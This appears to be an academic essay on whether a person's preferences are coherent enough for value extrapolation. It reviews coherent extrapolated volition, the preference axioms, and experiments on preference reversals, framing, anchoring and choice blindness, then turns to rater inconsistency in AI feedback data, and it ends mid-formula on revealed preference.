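# The coherence of individual preferences as a precondition for extrapolating a person's values

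## What extrapolating a person's values means and what it assumes about the person

Value extrapolation is the attempt to work out what a person would want if they knew more, reasoned better or reflected for longer. Moral philosophers have used the idea to define a person's good, economists to measure welfare when people choose badly, and AI researchers to describe what a very capable machine should aim at. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an Arbital encyclopedia page on the best-known AI proposal of this kind, gives a simple example of a modest, everyday version. Someone asks a friend to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, guessing that the person would have asked for it if they had seen what was there.

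The guess works because the person already has a fairly settled desire for a cold drink and lacks only a fact about the refrigerator. Extrapolating all of someone's values assumes much more. Their wants must be coherent enough to extrapolate, and people who disagree about whether wants meet this condition often disagree first about how much coherence it requires.

### Fred and the two boxes

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) introduced the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, A and B. He guesses A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*, and uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. A person's volition is therefore what they would want if their errors were corrected.

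He gives four reasons for thinking that whoever hands Fred box A has not helped him. Fred will be disappointed, and would have been happier with B. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond", and A was only his guess at which box that was. And he would have chosen B had he known where the diamond was. These claims are about different things (happiness, later regret, the content of a desire, and a choice in other circumstances), but they agree in Fred's case, so someone who reasons only from that example never has to decide which matters most. In other cases they can conflict. For example, a man who joins a monastery because he believes a false story may be happy there and never regret it, even though he would have stayed away had he known the truth.

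The example is also easy because only a single belief separates Fred from the Fred who knows better. Yudkowsky contrasts it with a case in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and the question is what the code of a friendly AI should look like. Fred would need years of education, and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Different possible future Freds would write different programs. Some of his present wishes are still relevant. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he does not know what a paperclip is.

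Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from facts about Fred's mind to a statement of his volition "the dynamic". He admits that the name doesn't guarantee that the procedure finds Fred's volition, since one could give the same name to a procedure that replaces Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### More knowledge, faster thought, a better self

Yudkowsky's full proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, concerns humankind as a whole. The part about individuals describes what we would want if we "knew more", "thought faster" and "were more the people we wished we were".

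The boxes illustrate the clause about knowledge. To illustrate faster thought, he imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. After another week of thinking, that person would see a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear, and would prefer it. In both cases, the person would find a better way to reach the same goal.

The clause about the better self applies to a person's goals. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts people. If we could inspect Fred's mind, we would find that he hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalisation. We would also find that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, that he hopes to become someone who does not hate, and that this hope will deepen over the years. If he hated less, he would be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes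 that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

That conclusion is clear only because the facts he stipulates are clear. If Fred were just as attached to a code of honour that demands revenge, "the person he wished he were" would describe two different people. Arbital's later statement of the clauses has the same difficulty. It lists more knowledge, more arguments considered, and greater self-knowledge with some added self-control, and it concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person ought to control which others. In the 2004 text, before working out Fred's volition, the AI asks whether Fred would want a given desire to count towards it at all, but there may be no answer if Fred is of two minds about the desire.

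### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky offers three measures for describing the outcome of an extrapolation, which he calls ad hoc. One of them, *spread*, is the degree to which the extrapolation has several probable outcomes rather than one predictable outcome. For example, there is spread if the best anyone can predict is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, but none if you will predictably want one or predictably not want one. Spread can come from quantum randomness, a fact nobody knows, or a calculation too hard to carry out.

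*Muddle* is the degree to which a person's extrapolated wishes contradict each other. For example, a person might not want a banana if they were given one, but complain indignantly that they did want one if they were refused it.

*Distance* is how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, they would readily agree with the wish once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the wish seemed obvious. At long distance, they would find it incomprehensible.

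Muddle and spread are easy to confuse, and much of the argument over coherence depends on distinguishing them. The banana complainer is muddled but perfectly predictable. Someone else might have spread without muddle if their values would end up orderly however their life went, but chance decided which values those were. Extrapolating a person's wish to be better can reduce spread, as in Yudkowsky's example of someone undecided between Detroit and Salt Lake City who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. It can also increase spread when a person is unsure what kind of person to become, because that uncertainty affects many other decisions.

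### Older relatives of the idea

In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, the economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true preferences. Manifest preferences show in behaviour and may rest on false beliefs, careless logic or strong emotion. True preferences are those the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. A person's rational wants are those consistent with their true preferences. Harsanyi insisted that the final test of what is good for a person must be their own wants. When we say that someone wants a thing that is bad for them, he thought, we can only mean that their own preferences "at some deeper level" conflict with what they are now trying to get. The theory therefore assumes that this deeper level exists. Years later,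 in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi gave an example similar to Fred's, in which Ron has pneumonia and asks for the wrong medicine. He added that informed preferences are theoretical constructs that nobody can observe directly.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagined a fully informed and rational version of a person and asked what that version would want the actual person to want if it were in the actual person's situation. In his example, Lonnie, a traveller with an upset stomach, craves milk. Lonnie-Plus, his idealised version, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse, and so would want him to want clear fluids. An undated LessWrong page on extrapolated volition as a moral theory counts Harsanyi's and Railton's accounts among the theory's closest antecedents. Welfare economists have a related approach called preference purification,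 which reconstructs the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe and criticise it in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*.

### What coherent preferences are

A *preference* is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether they show it by choosing, state it or only think it. The options must be described fully, including the circumstances. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on the foundations of economics, points out that "coffee or beer?" has no answer without them. A person can want coffee with cereal at seven in the morning and beer after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon without being inconsistent.

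*Transitivity* requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) shows how a sensible shopper can break this rule. She compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. Box 1 has a nicer red ball than box 2, box 2 has a nicer green ball than box 3, and box 3 has a nicer blue ball than box 1. In each pair, the other balls seem equally attractive to her, so she decides by the one difference she notices. She therefore prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1, and a dealer could in principle keep charging her to swap one box for another she prefers.

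Indifference can also fail to be transitive. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before, nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so each is as good as the next. Yet the first and last cups are clearly not equally good.

*Completeness* is the rule that for any two options, a person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda has a gap in their preferences. They are not indifferent, because they haven't judged the two to be equally bad. Many gaps are harmless. A diner who knows which of five dishes she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts gaps by whether and how the person could close them. Sometimes the person has a ranking but hasn't worked it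 out yet, and more thought or observation would close the gap in exactly one way. In other cases, the person could close the gap in several ways, and nothing about them settles which. Other gaps stay open because the person cannot weigh the competing considerations on a common scale.

*Independence of context* means that a ranking depends only on the options, not on irrelevant features such as the wording of the question or an extra item on the menu. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, which Infante and colleagues discuss, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were first given the mug and then considered selling it back valued it at a median of $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things.

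Whether a person's preferences are coherent depends on which options we count as different. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. If we treat "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" as different options, the cycle disappears, and the same move would clear anyone of inconsistency. Preventing this requires a rule about which differences count. The chapter on rationality cites the philosopher John Broome's rule that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Deciding whether preferences are coherent therefore requires a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, before any extrapolation begins.

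*Stability* means that the ranking lasts. A traveller who prefers the window seat to the aisle in May still prefers it in October. In practice it can be hard to tell an unstable preference from one that depends on context. In a 1998 field experiment that Infante and colleagues also describe, Read and van Leeuwen let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon were more likely to pick something unhealthy than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. This could be described as a preference that changes every afternoon, or as a stable preference that depends on how hungry the person is.

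A *dominant preference* is one that reliably prevails when it conflicts with the same person's other desires. Harsanyi's drug addict lacks one. He decides after careful reflection that he would be better off without the drug, and he seeks medical help, but he seldom resists when the urge comes. Harsanyi still accepts the considered judgement as the man's informed preference. The addict is hard to describe in the standard economic model, where people choose whatever they rank highest among the options they believe they have, so that he simply prefers the drug each time he takes it.

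### Why a utility function needs an ordering

A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options and equal numbers where the person is indifferent. The chapter on rationality gives an example in which Jill lists her options on lined paper, with the ones she prefers on higher lines and any she is indifferent between on the same line, and then numbers the lines. Any numbers that rise with the lines will do, so 1, 2, 3 works as well as 5, 80, 81. The numbers show only where each option ranks, not how much pleasure it brings or how useful it is.

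If Jill's preferences run in a circle, she cannot write the list. Preferring A to B, B to C and C to A would require

u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A),

and no number is greater than itself. Gaps cause a different problem. Of any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal, so if Jill has no ranking between the pyramids and the panda, a numbering will supply one that she does not hold. When the options are finite in number, completeness and transitivity are enough to guarantee a utility function; with infinitely many, the usual theorem adds a technical condition of continuity.

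Choices under uncertainty ask for more. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if preferences over acts obey a certain set of axioms, one can represent the person as ranking each act f by

U(f) = Σ P(Eᵢ) u(xᵢ),

where u(xᵢ) is the utility of an outcome and P(Eᵢ) is the probability the person gives to the circumstances in which the act leads to it. Here the sizes of the gaps between utilities carry information, since they fix how much risk the person would accept for a better outcome. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) sets out, Savage's axioms start from the same demand for a transitive and complete ordering and then add others. Experiments have found people violating some of those as well.

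### Four questions that people run together

*Does the person have one ordering now?* The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler describe a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever the director displays most prominently. In a passage that Infante and colleagues quote, they write that if the arrangement has a large effect, the customers' "true 'preferences' do not formally exist". That is a fair inference about cake and fruit, but the customers may still have a ranking between lunch and going hungry. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more broadly that people have layers of preferences, which differ in time horizon and level of abstraction, and that people partly construct these preferences in the interactions that are supposed to reveal them. Even if the preferences in each layer formed a consistent ordering, someone would still have to decide which layer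 had authority.

A person might have a preference ordering that no observer could recover from evidence. The mug experiment yields two valuations, and the data don't show which is mistaken. Someone who prefers x to y may also take y because they falsely believe x is unavailable. Railton observes that merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to affect the preferences one expresses. Failing to recover an ordering is therefore weak evidence that the person has none. It is just as easy to infer an ordering that doesn't exist, because an analyst can fit a neat ranking to a handful of answers that the respondent made up on the spot.

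Whether a person's preferences are coherent now does not settle whether idealising the person gives a determinate result. The hunter-gatherer Fred may have orderly wishes today and still become any of several different people as he learns. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions might settle on one topping after learning that these preferences are circular. Arbital discusses this example and allows that the answer might vary wildly with how the problem was explained. Railton suggests in a footnote how idealisation might give a definite result. We have fairly definite views about how a small change in belief would change a desire, as with Lonnie and the milk, and a large change in belief is a sequence of small ones. The small steps might therefore add up to a definite result for the fully informed person, if their order makes no difference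 in the end. He calls that a big "if". He would accept a tie between several equally good lives, since that would only make the person's good plural.

How coherent a person's preferences need to be depends on the proposal. Maximising a person's utility function over every possible outcome requires a complete ordering of those outcomes. But making sure that the pizza is not poisoned requires only the person's preferences about poison, which their circular preferences among toppings don't affect. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that coherent extrapolated volition "requires solving the whole extrapolation problem". That objection fits the most ambitious version of the proposal. However, Yudkowsky guessed in 2004 that people would want only emergency first aid for civilisation from it, and he thought a fairly rough extrapolation might be enough for that.

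### What "coherent" refers to in the proposal's name

In the term "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky uses "coherence" to mean strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions. He does not claim that each person's volition is coherent, and he writes in the same text that "any given human is inconsistent under reflection". He also does not assume that people's extrapolated volitions will agree. He answers the question of how his procedure forces them to cohere by saying that it forces nothing, and that humanity may turn out not to want anything in the relevant sense. *Positive Alignment* (2026) distinguishes its own programme from his partly by not assuming that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. In the 2004 text, Yudkowsky hoped for such an endpoint but allowed that there might not be one.

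Individual coherence still matters to the proposal, but issue by issue. Agreement between volitions counts only when they are free of muddle and spread on the issue in question, and muddled opposition counts for less. A minor, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. A person who contradicts themselves on one issue therefore has less say on that issue but keeps their say on the rest.

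If contradictions appeared everywhere, according to Arbital, we would probably have picked a silly way to construe people's volitions and should think again. That is hard to dispute for wishes as basic as not being killed. But used freely, this reply would let us blame every failure on the method and never question the assumption that there was a volition to find. Arbital does limit the reply by accepting that if every reasonable construal failed, we would have to look for some other notion of helping people.

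### The order of the work

An analyst extrapolating a person's values would first choose which of that person's answers and choices to count as evidence, because a careless questionnaire can produce cyclic preferences that the respondent would disown a minute later. The analyst would test the remaining evidence for consistency, then check whether the preferences last and whether they prevail over the person's other desires. Before trying to reconstruct an ordering, the analyst would have to work out which inconsistencies are mistakes and which are considered preferences that break an axiom. If the person's errors were unknown, the analyst would have to infer values and errors together from behaviour. The analyst could then ask what more knowledge and reflection would change. If no single ordering emerged, the analyst would still have to decide how to act for the person, and the more often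 this happened, the less reason there would be to treat the person's will as a definite object.

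## Choosing which answers and choices count as evidence of what a person wants

To find out what someone prefers, an analyst can look at what they choose, what they would pay, how they rate things on a scale, and what reasons they give. Economists have usually assumed that the first three agree. Someone who would rather spend a week in Wales than in Kent should pick Wales when offered both, be willing to pay more for it, and give it a higher mark out of ten. This assumption is called *procedure invariance*. If it held, the analyst could use whichever of these kinds of answer was easiest to collect. But since about 1970, psychologists have repeatedly got opposite rankings from the same people by asking what ought to be the same question in two ways.

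### Two bets worth the same

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, used pairs of bets like this one:

- The safe bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost identical:

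safe bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

A person could reasonably prefer either. But whichever they prefer, they should also put the higher price on it.

One college student did the opposite. He saw a version of this pair played for points on a roulette wheel. The safe bet had 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and the long shot had 11 in 36 of winning 1,600. According to Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript of an interview with him, he chose the safe bet all three times. When he priced the bets one at a time, he named 500, 650 and 550 points for the long shot, and 400 each time for the safe bet.

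He was typical. In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between the bets in six pairs and, about an hour later, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No money changed hands. In 42.5% of cases they chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and in 3.1% they did the reverse. They reported equally strong preferences whether or not their prices later contradicted their choices, so they were not indifferent between the bets.

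Careless answers would not produce this pattern. Suppose people truly prefer the safe bet in a proportion p of cases, and sometimes slip at random when choosing or pricing. Let a and d be the proportions of cases in which choice and price agree, on the safe bet and on the long shot respectively. Let b and c be the proportions in which they disagree in each direction. Then

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

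The results of the first experiment make the right-hand side about 0.29. But p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25, so no value of p fits.

Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment but the long shot needs a lot, and the students priced long shots an average of $3.56 above their expected value. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the odds.

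In another of their experiments, 14 students played the bets for real money, after long instructions and reminders of their earlier answers. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. The experimenters then interviewed eleven students and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so after a little persuasion, and three only after hearing how someone could use their answers to take their points through a series of trades. The other two refused, insisting that all their answers reflected their true feelings.

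### Economists try to make the effect vanish

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this result as it applied to economics in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed thirteen possible explanations, including weak incentives, confused participants and people behaving oddly because the experimenters were psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. Some of their students made hypothetical choices and others played for money. The reversals persisted, and were more common when money was at stake.

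| Experiment | Stakes | Price asked for | Chose safe bet but priced long shot higher | Chose long shot but priced safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first | Imaginary | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, second | Imaginary | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, third | Real | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott | Imaginary | Selling | 56% | 11% |
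| Grether and Plott | Real | Selling | 70% | 13% |

Each percentage is a share of the cases in which people had made that choice. The second experiment used different bets, but its lower rate of the main reversal also fits the proposed explanation. People name lower prices when buying than when selling, so they overprice long shots less as buyers. Lichtenstein and Slovic found in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* that casino patrons in Las Vegas also reversed their preferences, even on bets that would lose them money on average.

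Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman worked out where the inconsistency lies in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990). If a person's price for a bet is the sum they find exactly as good as the bet, a reversal implies

long shot ~ its price > price of safe bet ~ safe bet ≻ long shot,

where ~ means "as good as" and ≻ means "preferred to". That is a cycle. Either the person's preferences really run in a circle, or their prices don't match their preferences. To find out which, the experimenters added a sure sum of money that lay between the two prices, and had people choose between that sum and each bet. Someone with truly cyclic preferences would take the long shot over the sum and the sum over the safe bet. Someone who had overpriced the long shot would take the sum instead of it, despite having said that the long shot was worth more.

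Only 10% of the reversals were real cycles. About 66% came from overpricing the long shot, 6% from underpricing the safe bet, and 18% from both. The three psychologists concluded that people give more weight to information in the same units as the answer, so a dollar prize weighs more heavily when people state a price in dollars. They also found reversals in choices that involved no gambling, between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones.

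Most reversals leave a person's choices free of cycles, which is encouraging for someone who wants to recover an ordering. But this does not prove that choices show what a person wants more accurately than prices do, because the test uses choices as the standard and measures how far prices depart from it.

Similar reversals occur when people judge what is right. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, asked about pairs of treatments in which one was more effective and the other gave patients a better quality of life. Across three studies with 500 participants in total, people put more weight on effectiveness when they had to supply a number that would make the two treatments equal than when they chose between or rated them. Someone trying to learn a patient's medical values would therefore get different answers by asking for a number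 than by asking for a choice or rating.

### The same outcomes in different words

Even two choices can conflict if their wording differs. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% preferred to save 200 for certain. A second group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78% preferred the gamble.

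The effect has been replicated, but at about half its original size. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations, compared with 1.13 in the original.

There is more dispute about what the framing effect reveals. David Mandel argued in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014) that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. If so, the two groups faced different options, so choosing differently was not inconsistent. When he specified exact numbers, the effect disappeared. Studies with larger samples have since found a framing effect even when each option states both how many people will live and how many will die, so this reading probably explains only part of the effect. An analyst should still check what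 the person took the question to mean before recording an inconsistency.

A related finding has held up much worse in replication. In *Choosing versus Rejecting* (1993), Eldar Shafir described a custody case between one unremarkable parent and one with both striking strengths and striking weaknesses. Among people asked whom to award custody, 64% named the second parent, but so did 55% of those asked whom to deny it. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and weaknesses when they reject. Other researchers reran all eight of his problems with 1,026 people and found an average effect of about zero. Two problems reproduced his result, two showed the opposite and four showed no effect.

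### Prices that follow an irrelevant number

The price a person is willing to pay can also depend on a number they happen to have in mind. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that either answer might decide whether they really bought something. On average, the fifth of students with the highest numbers would pay $56 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the lowest would pay $16.

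Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might think anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for the ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for the better one. If she happens to agree to pay $25 for the ordinary bottle, she will then price the better one above $25 to be consistent. Her later answers will look as though they came from stable values, even though chance determined how high they were. An analyst who checks such answers against one another, as when looking for cycles, may therefore find nothing wrong.

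Later results for this experiment vary widely. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) found very weak effects on ordinary goods and none on bets. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) found clear effects in new versions with 392 students. After combining these data with earlier studies, the paper concluded that the effect is real but varies in size, and is stronger when the anchor numbers fall within the range of prices people find plausible.

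The original article also reported experiments in which people said how much they would want to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had first considered 10 cents asked for about 40. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List reran this experiment and concluded that anchoring is not robust when people put prices on things. But by their own estimate, quoted on the blog Data Colada, the higher number raised prices by 28.57%, about half the original effect.

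*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results on judgments of all kinds, finds a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after correction for publication bias. It also finds evidence that the effect is smaller or absent when the number is random or money is at stake. Both were true of the social security experiment, which is a reason to expect smaller effects in experiments like it. Irrelevant numbers can clearly move prices, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor guide to how much they usually move them.

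### Reasons for choices that people did not make

An analyst might try to settle conflicts between choices and prices by asking people to explain themselves. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested how far to trust such explanations in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the fifteen rounds used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

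They noticed at the time in only 13% of these rounds, and in no more than 26% even when later suspicions are counted. The rest of the time they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The explanations sounded as confident and detailed as those for real choices. This effect, *choice blindness*, also appeared in a supermarket, where shoppers tasted two jams or smelled two teas, picked one, and then received the other when they tried their choice again. They noticed in no more than a third of cases.

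Most people don't care much about strangers' faces or unfamiliar jams, but Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg found something similar with moral and political statements in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012). They secretly reversed two statements that participants had just rated, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversals as their own view.

In *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions* (2017), a follow-up in Argentina that found clearer limits, Andrés Rieznik and colleagues reported that some political answers were much harder to alter than others, depending on how confident people were and how strongly they agreed. People were also less confident in altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the change. Unlike an earlier Swedish experiment, this one did not shift voting intentions. A person can therefore fail to notice a swap and still have a view. These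 experiments undermine the assumption that a fluent explanation describes what led to the choice.

### Whether the preference existed before the question

Slovic concluded from these findings in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ranking ready to report, so they assemble one while answering, using whichever considerations the question brings to mind. Pricing a bet makes them think of the prize, for example, while choosing between bets makes them think of the odds. On this view, it may be a mistake to ask which answer is the person's real preference, because the person formed both preferences in response to the questions.

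A constructed preference still contains some information about what the person cares about, but some survey answers contain even less. The political scientist Philip Converse described such answers in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). American researchers had interviewed the same people in 1956, 1958 and 1960. When asked whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, many people changed their answers from one interview to the next. The 1956 answers matched the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 answers did, whereas they should have matched less well if people had gradually been changing their minds. This is the pattern one would expect if a small group held fixed views and everyone else answered more or less at random. Converse estimated that fewer than a fifth of the public had a real, stable attitude on the question. The others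 had *non-attitudes*, answers that people give out of politeness or embarrassment when they have no opinion.

Christopher Achen gave the opposite explanation in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), attributing most of the instability to vague questions. Once he corrected statistically for the resulting error, the underlying attitudes looked very stable. However, this correction assumes that people have an underlying attitude, which the question measures imprecisely.

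After failing to make preference reversals go away, Plott developed the best-known defence of settled preferences, the *discovered preference hypothesis*. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback to find out what they are. Their first answers to strange questions about bets would then be weak evidence against consistent preferences. In *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1993) had people bid for bets in repeated auctions. After five rounds, people's bids generally agreed with their choices, and the lopsided pattern of reversals had gone.

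List found something similar among traders in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003). At a sports-card show, he gave people one of two collectables and offered to swap it for the other. If owning an item made no difference to how much people liked it, about half should have swapped. Roughly 45% of dealers swapped, compared with fewer than a quarter of ordinary visitors. The gap between students' buying and selling prices for coffee mugs may therefore be largely due to inexperience.

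Still, practice may create a consistent preference instead of uncovering one. Cox and Grether got different results when people repeated the pricing task alone, so something about the auction mattered besides repetition. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found that bidders tend to move their bids towards the prices they have just seen, which might explain the difference. If so, auctions could make people's answers agree by giving everyone the same number to follow. Ariely and colleagues also report that the effect of their starting number did not fade as people heard the noise repeatedly.

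The case for settled preferences is strongest where people choose often, see the results soon, and compare things of the same kind. Even the students whose prices for wine rose with their social security numbers knew which wine they preferred. But they had no firm view of how much money a bottle was worth, and most questions that matter for value extrapolation are more like pricing the wine than choosing between bottles. Deciding how much privacy to give up for safety, or how many years of life to give up for less pain, requires comparing unlike things in a way few people have before.

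### People who rate AI answers

Companies that build language models face this problem on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the company trains the first model to score well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should first check whether the ratings express preferences at all. They sort ratings into four types:

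- Non-attitudes, which carry no information about what the rater values.
- Constructed preferences, which carry some information but depend on what the rater happened to notice.
- Measurement artefacts, which come from a confusing task or careless reading.
- Genuine preferences, which may still be only half formed.

They propose telling these apart by checking whether a rater gives similar answers when the same item comes up later, when its wording changes, when two options swap places, and when different items raise the same value. Low agreement over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. None of these checks can detect a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the researcher meant "informative", so someone has to ask the rater what they understood the word to mean.

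The researchers found some evidence in two existing datasets. In PRISM, they found 44 cases in which a person had scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person had given 10, 50 and 100 to a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello". They classed 25 of these 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, relying partly on their own view of which exchanges anyone could have a preference about. In PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests to an AI would be. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings fell within 15 points of each other, and 17% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a rewording of it.

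When Ghafouri and colleagues then left out the inconsistent raters, the majority judgment of whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests. More consistent raters tended to find the requests more harmful, and the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the inconsistent raters' errors did not simply cancel out.

"Inconsistent" here means the half of raters above the median, rather than a few unreliable people. When the researchers simulated panels of five raters, they counted 17 flipped requests with panels drawn only from the consistent half and 11 with panels drawn only from the inconsistent half, so some verdicts change whichever half one keeps. The measure of inconsistency is also indirect, because it compares how much a person's ratings vary within a topic, such as financial harm, with how much they vary across random sets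 of requests. Someone who judged each request on its details, and cared little about its topic, would count as inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether dropping these raters would produce better models. The result does show that choosing whose answers count as evidence can change the verdict before anyone has decided how to combine those answers.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

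Choices are the best guide to how a person ranks the options available to them, especially options they have chosen before and lived with. They are weaker evidence about anything the person has only read about. If rewording the options changes a person's choice even though the outcomes are the same, that choice may be poor evidence of what they want.

The prices a person gives can show how much more they value one thing than another of the same kind. Prices are also useful for finding limits, such as a price the person could not be persuaded to pay. An analyst should distrust prices that contradict the person's choices or vary with a number mentioned just beforehand. With bets and delayed payments, the analyst should first suspect that the largest prize has distorted the price.

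Ratings let an analyst ask about many things quickly. Their main weakness is that people can fill in a scale even when they have no view. Offering a "don't know" option and repeating a few items costs little. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating about 5% of items would add about 5% to the cost of a rating project. If someone's score for the same thing swings from one end of the scale to the other, it would be a mistake to average the scores and treat the result as a mild preference.

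Stated reasons are most useful for uncovering beliefs. Fred seems to want box A itself until he explains that he thinks the diamond is in it. Reasons also show which considerations a person endorses, which helps in working out what they would want on reflection. But they are poor evidence of what caused a choice, and if a person would defend the opposite choice just as readily, their reasons give the analyst little to extrapolate from.

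## Testing a set of choices for consistency

After deciding which choices to trust, an analyst can check whether a single ranking could have produced them. For a short list of pairwise choices, this means looking for cycles. But people often choose by dividing a limited budget among goods whose prices vary, and economists have a test for such choices that doesn't require guessing what the person likes.

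### Reading preferences from purchases

Suppose a shopper spends £10 on one basket of food when another would have cost £9. If she prefers more to less, she must like the basket she bought better, since she could have had the other one and something extra. Economists call a preference inferred this way a *revealed preference*. One bundle of goods is directly revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other would have cost the same or less. If she bought x when she could afford y, and y when she could afford z, then x is also revealed preferred to z.

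The *generalized axiom of revealed preference*, or GARP, forbids these inferences to contradict one another. If x is revealed preferred to z, the person must never buy z when x would have cost strictly less. In symbols, let xᵢ be the bundle that the person buys on occasion i, pᵢ the prices on that occasion, and p · x the cost of bundle x at prices p. Then GARP requires that

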